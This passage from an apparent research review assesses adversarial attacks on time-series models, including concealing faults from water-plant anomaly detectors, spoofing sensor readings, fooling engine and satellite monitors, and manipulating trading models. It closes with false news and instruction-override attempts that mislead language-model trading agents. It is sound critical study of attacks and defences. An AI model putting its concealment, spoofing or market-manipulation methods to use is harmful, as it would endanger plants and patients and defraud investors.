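| Interim, random | 46.9 | 19.3 |
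| Continuous, biased | 85.1 | 35.4 |
| Continuous, random | 139.2 | 43.8 |

One engine in the data set fails after 192 hours, so it has 62 hours left when the attack begins. An error of 139 hours is more than twice the engine's remaining life.

The random attack did more damage, but it was also larger. If its additions were spread evenly over their range, they averaged 0.03%, 1.5 times as much as in the biased attack. This difference in size could explain most of the difference in damage to the convolutional network, whose error was 1.5 to 1.6 times as high under the random attack as under the biased one.

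The percentages make the changes sound smaller than they are. If a temperature sensor reads about 640 degrees and normally varies by half a degree, adding 0.05% raises the reading by 0.32 degrees, more than half its usual variation. Even so, the attack involved no calculation like FGSM's, and the biased results show a weakness to ordinary calibration errors as much as to attackers.

For the one engine that Mode and colleagues plot, the networks overestimated the remaining life, as the attacker wanted. Two of them estimated around 200 hours while the true figure was falling below 100. The convolutional network's estimate jumped even higher, above its value at the start of the engine's life, which would probably prompt an inspection. Any large upward jump should prompt one, because an engine's remaining life doesn't increase unless someone repairs it, so a check on the estimates might catch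 an attack that a range check on the sensors misses.

The effect of the 20-hour attack took more than 45 hours to disappear. The recurrent network takes 80 hours of data as input at a time, so false readings stay in its input window long after the attacker stops. A version with a 70-hour window was slightly less accurate on clean data (an error of 6.9 hours), but the attacks affected it the least.

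### How physical links limit an attacker

A water tank shows what a stronger check can do. If the tank has a base of A square metres, its level after one hour must satisfy

new level = old level + (inflow − outflow) / A

If a tank has a base of 100 m², an inflow of 30 m³ per hour and an outflow of 20 m³ per hour, its level rises by 10 cm per hour. An attacker can report a constant level to hide this rise, but that contradicts the two flow meters unless the attacker also reports an inflow of 20 m³ per hour or an outflow of 30 m³ per hour. The false flow reading may in turn contradict another flow meter further along the pipe.

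The link between sensor readings stops helping once the attacker controls every sensor in the equation. The detector must also tolerate small mismatches, because real sensors are noisy. If it accepts a mismatch of 1 cm per hour, the attacker can shift the reported level by 24 cm in a day. A detector that adds up the mismatches would catch this drift, unless a harmless cause such as a slow leak or a poorly calibrated meter could also explain it.

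Few plants have a complete set of such equations, so researchers train networks to learn the links from recorded data. How well these networks resist an attacker depends on what they learned.

### Concealing faults in water systems

*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who has already interfered with a plant and wants to prevent the anomaly detector from raising an alarm. The detector is an autoencoder trained on normal operation. It raises an alarm when its mean squared reconstruction error, smoothed over recent time steps, exceeds a threshold.

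One data set came from a simulated water network with 43 variables and 14 attacks. The other came from WADI, a real but small water distribution testbed in Singapore, with 82 variables and 15 attacks. Erba and colleagues compared three ways to hide the attacks:

- Replay sends the detector readings recorded at the same time on an earlier, normal day.
- The white-box attack finds the reading that the detector rebuilds worst, replaces it with the normal value that most reduces the total error, and repeats until the error is below the threshold.
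- The black-box attack passes the readings through the attacker's own autoencoder, which has learned from eavesdropped data to turn abnormal readings into normal-looking ones. It never queries the detector, since a query could set off an alarm.

The table gives the detector's recall, here the share of attacked time steps that it flags. Without concealment, recall was 0.60 in the simulated network and 0.68 in the testbed.

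| Data | Variables altered | Replay | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | all 43 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Simulated | 25 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Simulated | 10 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Simulated | 4 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Simulated | those of one controller | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Testbed | all 82 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Testbed | 30 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| Testbed | 10 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
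| Testbed | 4 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Testbed | those of one controller | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

Replaying every variable conceals the attack almost perfectly because the readings come from a real day and agree with one another. Replaying only 25 of the 43 variables makes detection much more likely than no concealment, because the replayed tank levels don't match the current flows. This is the study's clearest evidence that the relationships a detector learns between variables can work against an attacker.

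The success of a replay attack seems to depend more on which sensors the attacker controls than on how many. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay backfires unless the attacker controls at least 95% of the variables, but their table doesn't support so general a rule. In the testbed, replaying 70 of 82 variables (85%) lowered recall to 0.55, and replaying only four lowered it further, to 0.44. In the simulated network, replaying the variables of a single controller lowered recall to 0.36, nearly as far as the two calculated attacks did. A controller's sensors probably sit close together and measure linked quantities, so replaying all of them leaves fewer contradictions between readings.

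The rows with a fixed number of variables also favor the attacker, because Erba and colleagues picked the variables that the unrestricted attacks had changed most often for each fault. A real attacker would usually be limited to the sensors they could access. The controller rows are therefore more realistic, and even there the white-box attack reduced recall in the testbed from 0.68 to 0.12.

An attacker may also be unable to read the sensors that they can't alter. When the black-box attacker could read only one controller's variables, recall was 0.39 in the simulated network and 0.45 in the testbed, compared with 0.34 and 0.36 when the attacker could read everything. Having less training data made little difference in the simulated network, where an attacker with 5% of the normal recordings still lowered recall to 0.22. The paper gives two contradictory figures for the same test on the testbed,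 0.24 and 0.50.

The black-box attack also worked on detectors with other designs. When the attacker altered all 43 variables, recall fell from 0.63 to 0.12 for a recurrent detector and from 0.67 to 0.18 for a convolutional one. The attack transferred better than most attacks on classifiers do, probably because the attacker imitates the plant's normal behaviour rather than exploiting the weaknesses of a particular model.

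Recall calculated over time steps can make concealment look more successful than it is. Suppose an attack on the plant lasts ten minutes and the detector checks the readings every second. At a recall of 0.12, it still raises an alarm for 72 of the 600 seconds, and an operator may need only one alarm to start investigating. An average of 0.12 could also mean that the detector misses most attacks entirely and detects a few for their whole duration. The number of attacks that raise no alarm would be more useful to the operator.

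Erba and colleagues ran a live test on the WADI testbed, manipulating the plant in five ways for 1 to 22 minutes each. The detector caught four of the five manipulations when the readings were left unaltered, and none when either calculated attack altered them. It had also raised two ten-minute false alarms during seven hours of normal operation. The black-box attack needed about 5 milliseconds per step, and readings were 10 seconds apart, so such an attack can keep pace with a running plant. The attacker controlled every variable, which is the easiest case, so the test does not show that partial control would be enough on a live plant.

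### Hiding an attack from start to finish

Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, set the attacker the stricter goal of avoiding every alarm throughout an attack. They used data from SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore, recorded over seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks. They merged two pairs of back-to-back attacks, leaving 34.

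The detector is a recurrent network that predicts each sensor's next reading from all the earlier readings. It adds up each sensor's prediction errors over ten steps and raises an alarm if any sum is too large. An attacker can conceal what is happening in the plant by simply sending the network's own prediction as a sensor's next reading, which makes the error for that sensor zero. Errors at sensors outside the attacker's control can still trigger an alarm, so the attacker may also have to optimise the false readings to keep those errors small.

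The optimisation is harder than for an image classifier because each false reading is both an input for predicting later readings and the target for the network's previous prediction. Changing a reading to reduce one error changes the target for another. Zizzo and colleagues found cases where following the gradient increased the total error and the best step was in the opposite direction. They needed an optimiser that searches for a suitable step size each time, whereas FGSM uses a fixed step.

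| | 12 continuous sensors | 26 sensors and actuators |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected without concealment | 24 of 34 | 29 of 34 |
| Detected attacks that concealment hid completely | 23 | 27 |
| Average number of channels altered | 2.87 | 3.74 |
| Hidden attacks that also fooled a retrained detector | 18 of 23 | 15 of 27 |

Altering about four of the 26 channels was usually enough to hide an attack, while replay needed more than ten. When the attacker controlled only the continuous sensors, replay hid just two attacks, because the replayed readings contradicted the true states of pumps and valves.

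A learned link between sensors can even help the attacker. In one example, an attack that drained a tank raised alarms on two water-level sensors and two flow sensors. When the attacker altered the reading of just one level sensor, all four alarms stopped. The network uses the level to predict the flows, so a suitable false level made it predict the abnormal flows. The physical equation for a tank is less vulnerable because it fixes how much the level must change for a given flow. A network learns a looser relationship, and an attacker with access to it can look for false values that make an abnormal flow seem normal.

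Attacks with wider effects were harder to hide. For the continuous sensors, the attacker had to alter an average of 5.63 sensors to hide attacks that raised alarms on six or more, and 1.4 to hide the others. Random noise on sensors that the attacker didn't control caused the three failures. Noise is a modest defence here, because the attacker had planned the false readings to stay just below the alarm threshold.

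These results assume an attacker who knows the detector completely and can predict the plant's true behaviour, apart from sensor noise, throughout the attack. The transfer test relaxes only the first assumption, and only slightly, because the retrained detector had the same design and training data as the original. Even so, on the full set of channels, nearly half of the hidden attacks were no longer fully hidden from the retrained detector. The results are therefore better evidence about the worst case than about a typical intruder.

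### Simple spoofing against detectors without a physical model

Many attackers would know far less. *No Need to Know Physics* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2020) tested four published detectors that learn from data without using physical equations or deep networks. The attacker knew neither the plant's physics nor the detector's thresholds, and could replace the readings during a fault in three basic ways. The first reported each sensor's average value throughout, the second drew random values with the sensor's usual average and spread, and the third replayed earlier readings.

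| What the detector checks | Recall, no spoofing | Constant | Random | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical pattern of one sensor | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Learned rules linking 43 variables | 0.47 | 0.0005 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Prediction errors for one sensor | 0.28 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.005 |
| Three sensors together, now and 100 steps later | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Three of the detectors missed a sensor frozen at its average, which a person would notice at once on a plot. Constant readings evaded the prediction-based detector because a value that never changes is easy to predict. They evaded the detector with learned rules because most of its rules apply only when the readings show an event, such as a valve opening.

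The detector with learned rules also gave little protection against partial control, although it was supposed to check links between variables. Holding three of the 43 variables constant lowered its recall only to 0.37, but holding four lowered it to 0.01. A method can therefore use readings from several sensors and still fail to enforce the links between them.

Random values evaded the prediction-based detector once Erba and Tippenhauer made them less variable. When the values had half the sensor's usual spread, the detector's recall fell to 0.005. The values still jumped in a way that no real pressure could, but the jumps were too small to trigger the alarm.

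The fourth detector resisted every attack except a replay of all three sensors. Replaying two of the three reduced its recall only to 0.77. To find out why, Erba and Tippenhauer retrained it with less information. When it was given two readings from a single sensor, 100 steps apart, all the spoofing methods reduced its recall to zero. When it was given readings from all three sensors at a single moment, it still caught spoofing with average values but completely missed spoofing with medians. The detector needed to check both how the sensors relate to each other and how they change over time.

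This experiment is stronger evidence for checking linked sensors over time than the comparison of the four detectors, because it varies one design and keeps the data the same. The four detectors ran on different data, and the resistant one had the easiest task, with three sensors from a simulator. Erba and Tippenhauer had to rebuild two of the others from their published descriptions, and for one of these they could not reproduce the original results on two data sets. They also did not test attacks optimised against the resistant detector, so its recall of 1.00 applies only to simple spoofing.

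High detection rates on recorded data can mislead even without spoofing. In *A False Sense of Security?*, Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) examined industrial detectors trained on both attacks and normal traffic. Published scores for such detectors exceed 99%, but the usual tests contain the same types of attack as the training data. When they left a type out of training, detection fell to between 3.2% and 14.7% for some types. The resistant detector in the previous experiment was also trained on abnormal data, but a version trained only on normal data resisted the spoofing equally well, so training on attacks doesn't explain its robustness.

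### Gradient attacks on spacecraft and server monitors

The attacks on water systems could change a reading to any normal value, but only on some sensors. In *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability*, Tariq, Le and Woo (2022) instead limited each change to 0.1 standard deviations but allowed changes to any number of sensors. They applied FGSM and PGD to several deep anomaly detectors, using a synthetic dataset and data from a Mars rover, two satellites and a set of computer servers. They report that performance fell as low as 0%.

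The Korean Aerospace Research Institute uses one of the detectors and supplied telemetry from its KOMPSAT-5 satellite. In a plotted example, the detector found the anomaly in the original readings but marked the whole altered series as anomalous. Unlike the attacks in the water studies, which suppress true alarms, this one produces false alarms.

A fall in a detector's F1 score may not show whether an attack caused false alarms or missed anomalies. Anomalies make up 1% of the KOMPSAT-5 data. If an attack makes the detector flag everything, 99% of its alarms are false and its F1 score is about 0.02, almost the same as the zero it would get for flagging nothing. In the soil-moisture satellite's data, where 13% of readings are anomalous, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.23, so a score near zero would have to come from missed anomalies.

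Limiting each sensor to a small change also doesn't keep the readings consistent with one another. In the tank example, raising the inflow reading slightly and lowering the level reading slightly could pass a separate check on each sensor but fail a joint one. Gradient attacks choose the sign of each change to increase the model's error, regardless of whether the combination is physically possible. If the detector has learned the relationships between sensors well, such changes could easily raise false alarms, because the altered readings are inconsistent. Hiding a real fault is harder, because the altered readings must look consistent to the model.

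### Links in data from patients

Some of a patient's measurements are also related closely enough to check against one another. Hospital monitors often record systolic, diastolic and mean blood pressure. With a systolic reading of 120 and a diastolic reading of 80, the mean is about 93. If an attacker lowers the systolic value to 90 and leaves the mean at 93, the average pressure is higher than the peak, which is impossible. The hospital experiment by Joe and colleagues, in which an attacker steered hourly predictions of death, limited the size of each change, but such a limit does not ensure that related readings stay consistent.

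In an electrocardiogram, the voltage in lead II equals the sum of the voltages in leads I and III. Changing only one of the three breaks this rule, so checking the rule can reveal the attack. But many machines measure only two of the leads and calculate the third from them. If the attacker alters the signals before that calculation, the rule still holds and the check misses the attack.

Small jagged noise is easy to recognise in a heartbeat recording, so a more convincing attack would change the waveform in ways that a heart could produce, such as a slightly wider wave or a later beat. Such a change can be much larger than noise and still look natural. But if it copies a real sign of disease, the new diagnosis may be correct for the altered trace, which is the problem that Belkhouja and Doppa identified in chlorine data. A test would need a cardiologist to confirm that the correct label had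 not changed.

An attacker could also change the order of events and leave every value genuine. For example, moving a drug dose from after a fall in blood pressure to before it could make the treatment look like the cause. Neither a range check nor any limit on how far a value may change would detect this. Only reliable time stamps, or a second record of when staff gave the drug, would reveal it.

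For blood glucose, the main constraint on an attack is how fast the readings change. A jump from 110 to 250 mg/dL within five minutes would suggest a faulty sensor, but the same rise over an hour and a half could follow a meal. Normal variation also differs between patients. If one person's glucose usually varies by 20 mg/dL and another's by 60, a false rise of 40 stands out only in the first record. A detector with one threshold for everyone will either miss attacks on patients like the second or raise false alarms for them. Setting a threshold for each patient might help, as might training the detector on the steadier records, though a detector trained only on those could mistake other patients' ordinary variation for an attack.

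Here too, the harm depends on the direction of the error. A falsely high glucose reading can lead to an unnecessary dose of insulin and dangerously low glucose within hours, while a falsely low one may delay a dose the patient needs. A useful test would count the harmful treatment decisions that result from false readings.

### When the plant or patient would have reacted

Recorded data do not show how a system would respond to altered readings, and how much this matters depends on where the attacker intervenes. Erba and colleagues assume that the false readings go only to a monitoring system that sends no commands back. The controllers keep using the true readings, so the plant behaves as it did in the recording, at least until someone acts on an alarm. Recorded data therefore give a fairly realistic test of this kind of concealment.

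The engine data also suit their purpose. The simulated engines ran to failure without maintenance, as a real engine would if the airline postponed a repair because of a false estimate. But the data can't show whether the airline would believe the estimate, or whether a pilot would notice unusual vibration first.

Testing an attack on recorded data is much less realistic when the false reading controls something. If a falsely high glucose reading makes a pump give insulin, the patient's true glucose falls, but the later values in the recording come from a patient who never received that dose. To hide the fall, the attacker would have to falsify the readings by larger and larger amounts, and the patient might feel ill and check with a second device. A test on the recording doesn't capture how the harm and the chance of discovery grow over time.

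Zizzo and colleagues found that the normal readings of a water-conductivity sensor in SWaT soon drifted outside the range seen in training, so they left out the chemical sensors. This removed a source of false alarms, but also a set of readings that an attacker would otherwise have had to keep consistent. Erba and Tippenhauer saw some alarms return after the spoofing stopped, probably because the plant had not yet recovered from the physical effects of the attack. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would have to keep falsifying readings until the plant recovered.

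A strong attacker can fail when the same false readings must both cause the intended physical damage and fool the detector. Zizzo and colleagues describe an earlier study in which the attacker could not send separate readings to the detector. The attacker knew the detector completely and knew every future state of the system, but the study found no effective attack. The result covers only one detector design, but it suggests a practical defence, which is to make sure that the detector and the controllers receive the same readings. An attacker then cannot send normal readings to the detector while the controllers act on abnormal ones.

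## Tests on market data

An attacker who wants to move a share price on an exchange has to buy or sell real shares, because the price changes only when people trade. The order book, which lists the offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet, is easier to influence. Every trader who subscribes to the exchange's data sees it. A new order appears there almost at once, and the trader who placed it can often cancel it before anyone accepts. An attacker can also bypass the exchange by breaking into a broker's data feed and falsifying the prices that its customers receive, and anyone can post false news where trading software will read it.

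### Altered prices and sampled forecasts

In *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020) attacked a forecaster that predicts a probability distribution for each future price. The forecaster draws a random price from the first day's distribution, feeds that price back in to get the second day's distribution, and so on. Averaging the ten-day returns from many such price paths gives the expected return.

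A white-box attacker needs to know how this average responds to each past price, but the random draws get in the way of the gradient. Dang-Nhu and colleagues compared two solutions. The score-function estimator weights each path's outcome by how much a small change to the input would alter the probability of that path. Reparametrization instead writes each draw as

y = μ + ησ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation that the model predicts, and η is a random number drawn in advance. With the η's held fixed, the path depends on the past prices in an ordinary way, and backpropagation can compute the slopes.

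Suppose the model predicts each day's price with a mean equal to the previous day's price and a standard deviation of $2. Raising the last known price by $1 then raises every path by $1, so reparametrization gives the correct slope of 1 from a single path. The score-function estimator is also correct on average, but over ten days its estimate from one path is typically off by about 3.3. With 50 paths, the number used in the stock experiments, it is still off by about 0.5.

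The attack measures each change relative to the price:

‖δ‖ₓ = √(Σ(δᵢ/xᵢ)²)

This makes the budget the same in dollars and cents. With ε = 0.016, the attacker can change one price by 1.6%, or all 241 daily prices in the input window by 0.10% each.

The experiments used shares in the S&P 500 index from 1990 to 2000. In one test, the model labelled each share "buy", "sell" or "uncertain", and the attacker tried to force a "buy" or a "sell". At ε = 0.1, or 0.64% on every price, reparametrization succeeded in about 80% of cases. In another test, an investor bought the ten shares with the highest predicted returns and bet against the ten with the lowest. Without an attack, this strategy earned about 0.96% over ten days. An attack with ε = 0.016 was enough to turn the gain into a loss.

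That loss depends on an attacker who knows future returns, because the method sets each share's target by reversing its actual return. The attacker may also alter the price history of every share, while the real outcomes stay the same. Because trading can't change past prices, the test fits an attacker who falsifies a stored database much better than it fits manipulation by trading, which is how Dang-Nhu and colleagues present the attack. The test compares the two estimators only with each other, not with random changes.

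The method also worked on household electricity data, where an attack with ε = 1.0 made the forecast for one hour of the next day at least 20% too low in 70% of cases.

### Misleading orders

Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, attacked models that use order-book data. They used the ten best buying prices and ten best selling prices for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia in September and October 2019. They averaged these prices at intervals of a hundredth of a second, weighting each price by the number of shares on offer. Each model took one minute of averages (6,000 values) and predicted whether the average would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds.

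The attacker may only add orders for whole shares at prices already in the order book. Suppose buyers want 1,000 shares at $8.99 and sellers offer 1,000 at $9.01, so the average price, weighted by shares, is $9.00. If the attacker offers another 500 shares at $9.01, the average rises to $9.002, even though extra supply would normally suggest a falling price.

Goldblum and colleagues built a simulation that adds these orders to the recorded book. Each order stays in the book until a trade occurs at its price, and the simulation then counts it as filled. The simulation is differentiable, so the attack can use gradients to adjust the orders step by step. The attack's budget was $100,000 of capital, the money the attacker would need if every order were filled. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points and the average capital that successful attacks needed.

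| Share | Model | Clean accuracy | Random orders | Attack | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Linear | 34.7% | −0.3 | −18.0 | $26,808 |
| Ford | Feed-forward network | 36.6% | −3.4 | −29.3 | $24,055 |
| Ford | Recurrent network | 36.4% | −0.9 | −14.6 | $10,340 |
| General Electric | Feed-forward network | 36.9% | −3.2 | −27.0 | $23,853 |
| Nvidia | Feed-forward network | 35.7% | −1.3 | −8.1 | $49,556 |
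| Nvidia | Recurrent network | 37.1% | −1.2 | −1.6 | $5,327 |

For Ford, the attacker's orders made up at most 0.4% of the shares in the order book. The attack cost less than $1 on average, counting gains and losses on any shares bought or sold but not transaction fees.

Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the models are robust to noise because random orders with a budget of more than $2 million had little effect. The table doesn't support this. Random orders lowered the feed-forward network's accuracy on Ford from 36.6% to 33.1%, eliminating its advantage over guessing, which would give 33.3%. Random disturbance can hardly push accuracy much lower, because some wrong predictions become right by luck, so the number of correct predictions that changed would be a better measure. The crafted orders still clearly did more, cutting accuracy to 7% with about 1% of the capital.

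Nvidia was harder to attack than Ford because adding even one share was a relatively large change. Nvidia's shares cost about $180, compared with $9 for Ford, and its trading volume was about a fifth as large.

This first attack requires the attacker to see the whole minute in advance, know the correct label and have access to the model. Goldblum and colleagues therefore also tested universal perturbations, which are fixed schedules of how many shares to offer at each level of the book and at each moment. They fitted the schedules to past Ford data to make the model give a chosen prediction, then used them on later days and on other models.

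| Model under attack | Schedule from linear model | Schedule from feed-forward network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Feed-forward network | 23.8% | 36.1% |
| Recurrent network | 31.2% | 40.5% |

The percentages are shares of inputs that the model had labelled correctly and that did not already have the target label. The orders came to about 1% of the book. Larger orders helped only moderately. In one comparison, raising their size from 0.9% to 3.8% of the book increased the success rate from 36% to 46%.

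The recurrent network was the hardest to attack with its own gradients but the easiest to fool with a schedule computed elsewhere, so its apparent resistance was probably a failure of the gradient attack, as with TimeMoE. Even the best results of the universal attack are hard to judge because it has no random baseline. Relabelling inputs at random would give a third of them the target label. The schedule also fits a particular minute, so a model that makes another prediction a few seconds later receives the same orders in different positions.

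Some of the computed orders resemble spoofing, in which a trader places orders to fake supply or demand and often cancels them before anyone accepts them. Spoofing has been illegal in the United States since 2010, so an attacker who cancels orders to avoid the cost of having them filled takes a legal risk.

### One pattern for a whole price feed

*Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the attacker controls the data feed. The attacker could be a dishonest broker, or someone who has hacked a broker or one trader's connection. Controlling a broker is more dangerous because the same false prices can reach many customers.

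The targets were three neural networks that each read 25 minutes of prices and predict whether the price will be higher or lower five minutes later. Their accuracy on the test data was between 65.6% and 68.3%. The attacker wants them always to predict a rise, and prepares a single pattern of changes in advance:

1. Start with no change and take a batch of past windows.
2. If too few of them produce the prediction "rise", use an iterated gradient attack to find a small extra change that corrects this.
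3. Add the extra change to the pattern, and shrink the pattern if it exceeds the size limit.
4. Repeat with further batches until the pattern works on enough windows.

Nehemya and colleagues fitted each pattern to 120 windows from three days in January 2018 and tested it on the following six weeks. When the attacker had full access to the model, the patterns made it predict a rise in more than 92% of windows on average, compared with roughly half before the attack. The patterns gradually became less effective over the weeks and were least effective in the fifth, when the market fell sharply.

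They set the change at about 0.02% of the share price and tested no other relative size, so the results don't show how damage grows with the size of the change. They did compare shares in three price ranges.

| Average share price | Average change | Predicted to rise under attack | Predictions changed by attack | Predictions changed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,100 | $0.266 | 91.4% | 41.4% | 15.6% |
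| $545 | $0.152 | 89.6% | 39.6% | 16.0% |
| $141 | $0.036 | 93.9% | 43.9% | 18.1% |

Random alterations changed about two fifths as many predictions as the attack did, although Nehemya and colleagues say that they have no major effect. An alteration of 0.026% is also larger than it looks, because it is about half the typical one-minute move (about 0.05%) of a share that typically moves by 1% over a 390-minute trading day. The attack's main advantage is that nearly all its alterations produce the same prediction, while random ones shift predictions both ways.

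A pattern computed on one network worked almost as well on the other two, with success rates of 94% to 95% for IBM and 93% to 95% for Apple. The test conditions favoured transfer, because the three networks used the same training data and reduced the prices to the same 17 features. Traders who build on the same public code might share the weakness, but the experiment provides little evidence about a firm with its own software.

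The tests also apply the pattern to separately chosen windows, without following Su and colleagues' one-value rule. An attacker would need up to 25 versions of each price to use this against a bot that predicts every minute.

Nehemya and colleagues tested two kinds of defence, giving the defender the large advantage of already knowing the attacker's pattern. Of two detectors trained to recognise the pattern, one mostly failed and the other raised many false alarms. Both got worse as the weeks passed. Adversarial training was more effective but made the model less accurate. When altered examples made up 40% of the retraining data, the share of windows predicted to rise fell from over 90% to about 70%, but accuracy on clean data fell from almost 70% to just under 60%. About half of the windows would be predicted to rise even without the attack, so the defence removed about half of the attack's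 effect, along with more than half of the model's advantage over guessing.

Nehemya and colleagues also suggest a third defence, which they did not test: buying data from several brokers and discarding prices that don't match. This costs more, and genuine feeds can differ slightly because of errors and delays. But it seems the best of the three defences against an attack on a single feed, because the defender doesn't have to tell a false price movement from a real one. Regulators could make the same comparison afterwards, when speed no longer matters.

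### One altered value

*Investigating machine learning attacks on financial time series models* (Gallagher, Pitropakis and colleagues, 2022) tests how much damage an attacker can do by changing one input out of 30, a perturbation rate of 3.3%. The model, a convolutional network, reads 30 daily changes in Google's share price and recommends buying or selling based on the expected price two weeks later. The attack tries changing each input separately and keeps the most damaging change. For comparison, the paper also tests FGSM on all 30 inputs.

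The single-value attack did about half as much damage as FGSM, both to a measure of classification quality and to profits in a trading simulation. But it could change a value by up to $10.42, compared with about $4.54 for FGSM. Its single change was 42% as large as the full FGSM change in Euclidean terms, so the damage is less surprising than the low perturbation rate suggests. Neither attack was compared with random perturbations.

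The model's inputs are differences between successive prices, so changing one input is also different from changing one price. Adding $10 to one difference raises every later price by $10. If an attacker raised only one day's price by $10, that day's difference would rise by $10 and the next day's would fall by $10. The attack therefore has a low perturbation rate in the model's input but may have a very high one in the original price series.

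Gallagher and colleagues also tested an attack on the training data. They left the prices unchanged but swapped the "buy" and "sell" labels on the 10% of training windows where a clean model lost the most money. Retraining on this data turned a simulated profit of $2,748 into a loss of $915.

### False posts and news

Some stock predictors use social media posts as well as prices. *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on three of them. The attacker couldn't edit other people's posts, but could add a post that quoted a genuine tweet with one word replaced by a near-synonym. The attacker used gradient-based optimisation to choose the tweet, the word and its replacement.

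Depending on the model, the best version of the attack reversed 16% to 20% of correct predictions, while random replacements reversed 5% to 12%. The advantage was clearest for the Stocknet model, where the attack reversed 16.8% and random replacements 4.5%. Allowing more words and more tweets helped only slightly. Replacing the original tweet worked much better than adding a second one, presumably because the genuine text was no longer there to counteract the attack.

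In a two-year trading simulation starting with $10,000, the attack cost the investor another $3,200. The strategy seems to have lost money even without the attack, so Stocknet was already a poor guide for trading. Xie and colleagues also measured success only on predictions that were correct before the attack, and a real attacker would not know which those were.

Trading agents built on language models can read ordinary news, so an attacker may not need to optimise individual words. In *TradeTrap* (2025), fabricated news and social media posts misled agents without any change to the price data. One agent's total return fell to 5.26%, and its Sharpe ratio, which compares return with volatility, fell from 4.34 to 3.20. The false stories also influenced another agent's decisions, but its returns stayed stable, probably because the structure of its trading procedure limited the harm. *Poisoning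 Agentic Alpha* (2026) points out that some of the *TradeTrap* attacks require access to the operator's own systems, so an attacker who can only post in public could not carry them out.

In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested that weaker attacker on an agent that used GPT-4o-mini to trade 15 US stocks. An attack counted as successful if it changed the agent's decision to buy, sell or hold, or the number of shares.

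| False input | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Concrete report of an event | 79% |
| Panel of technical indicators | 65% |
| Same conclusion from several apparent sources | 62% |
| Selected evidence | 53% |
| General claim about market mood | 51% |
| Attempts to override the agent's instructions | 14% |

None of the decisions changed in 150 repeat runs without false input, so random variation in the model's answers doesn't explain these results. In separate tests based on particular kinds of event, 87% of the successful attacks produced the action the attacker intended.

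Of these, the indicator panel is the most similar to false price data. It changed 91% of decisions when the agent would otherwise have held, but only 12% when it would have bought. Wang and Saxena attribute the difference to the genuine indicators in the agent's input, which already supported buying and contradicted the panel. As in the water plants, false data is less effective when the model has true data to compare it with. Concrete reports worked in both cases because the agent had nothing to check them against. The most effective reports changed the decision for all 15 shares, but the same claims had no effect without the wording that made them look credible.

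Larger and newer models than GPT-4o-mini were also vulnerable. GPT-4o ignored the indicator panels but still acted on false reports in 93% of cases, and the newer GPT-5 did no better. A companion study, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), gave three recent models 300 shares and one unsourced false report. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in every case and GPT-5.6 Luna in 77%, nearly always the whole holding.

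Tests with well-known hoaxes can overstate how well models resist false reports. Given a famous false report from 2013, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases and often identified the report as a hoax. Replacing the president's name with his title raised the figure to 96%. Gemini had evidently memorized the original report, which would not help it against a new hoax.

### Costs, counter-trades and profit

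Moving a price by trading costs an attacker money, and other traders may push the price back. Gallagher and colleagues mention this problem but don't model it. The simulated market in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* gives an idea of the cost. In calm conditions, each share bought raises the price by $0.0004. Whenever the price is above its true value of $100, other traders sell 80 shares per second for each dollar of the difference.

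At ε = 0.016, Dang-Nhu and colleagues' attack can change a single price by at most 1.6%. To raise the price that much, from $100 to $101.60, an attacker would have to buy 4,000 shares. Holding it there for one minute would mean buying another 7,680 shares as other traders sold. The attacker would then have spent about $1.18 million on shares that would lose about $15,500 in value when the price returned to $100. Selling them would push the price down and add to the loss. The attack would make money only if misled traders bought the shares at an average of more than $101.33.

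The studies differ in how much of this they include.

| Study | Cost of changing the input | Other traders' response | Money reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dang-Nhu and colleagues | not modelled | none | victim's return |
| Goldblum and colleagues | capital and trading losses, no fees | none | attacker's cost |
| Nehemya and colleagues | not modelled | none | none |
| Gallagher and colleagues | not modelled | mentioned only | victim's profit |
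| Xie and colleagues | not modelled | none | victim's loss |
| *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* | none for trading, since the attacker only posts | modelled | victims' losses |

An attacker who uses false data to make a bot buy at the wrong moment profits only by holding a suitable position and closing it at a better price. The bot's loss may go to whoever happened to sell. In the Ford experiment, $24,055 would buy about 2,700 shares, so a one-cent rise would be worth $27 before fees. The simulation replays recorded trades, so it can't show whether the attacked model's orders would raise the price even that much.

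A hacked price feed has a similar limitation. The bot sees false prices, but its orders go to the real market, and even a bot that always predicts a rise is right about half the time on the balanced test data. Unless the bot trades in large amounts, or many bots react together, its mistakes give the attacker little to exploit.

Posting false news costs much less than buying shares, and a single report can reach many agents at once. In the simulated market, each agent holds 300 shares and makes a decision every four minutes. A false report made the price fall by at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 agents based on DeepSeek, in 92% of runs with 200, and in all runs with 300. The price recovered within minutes as other traders bought the cheap shares. Wang and Saxena note that an attacker could profit by selling borrowed shares before posting the report, but would have to buy them back before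 the recovery.

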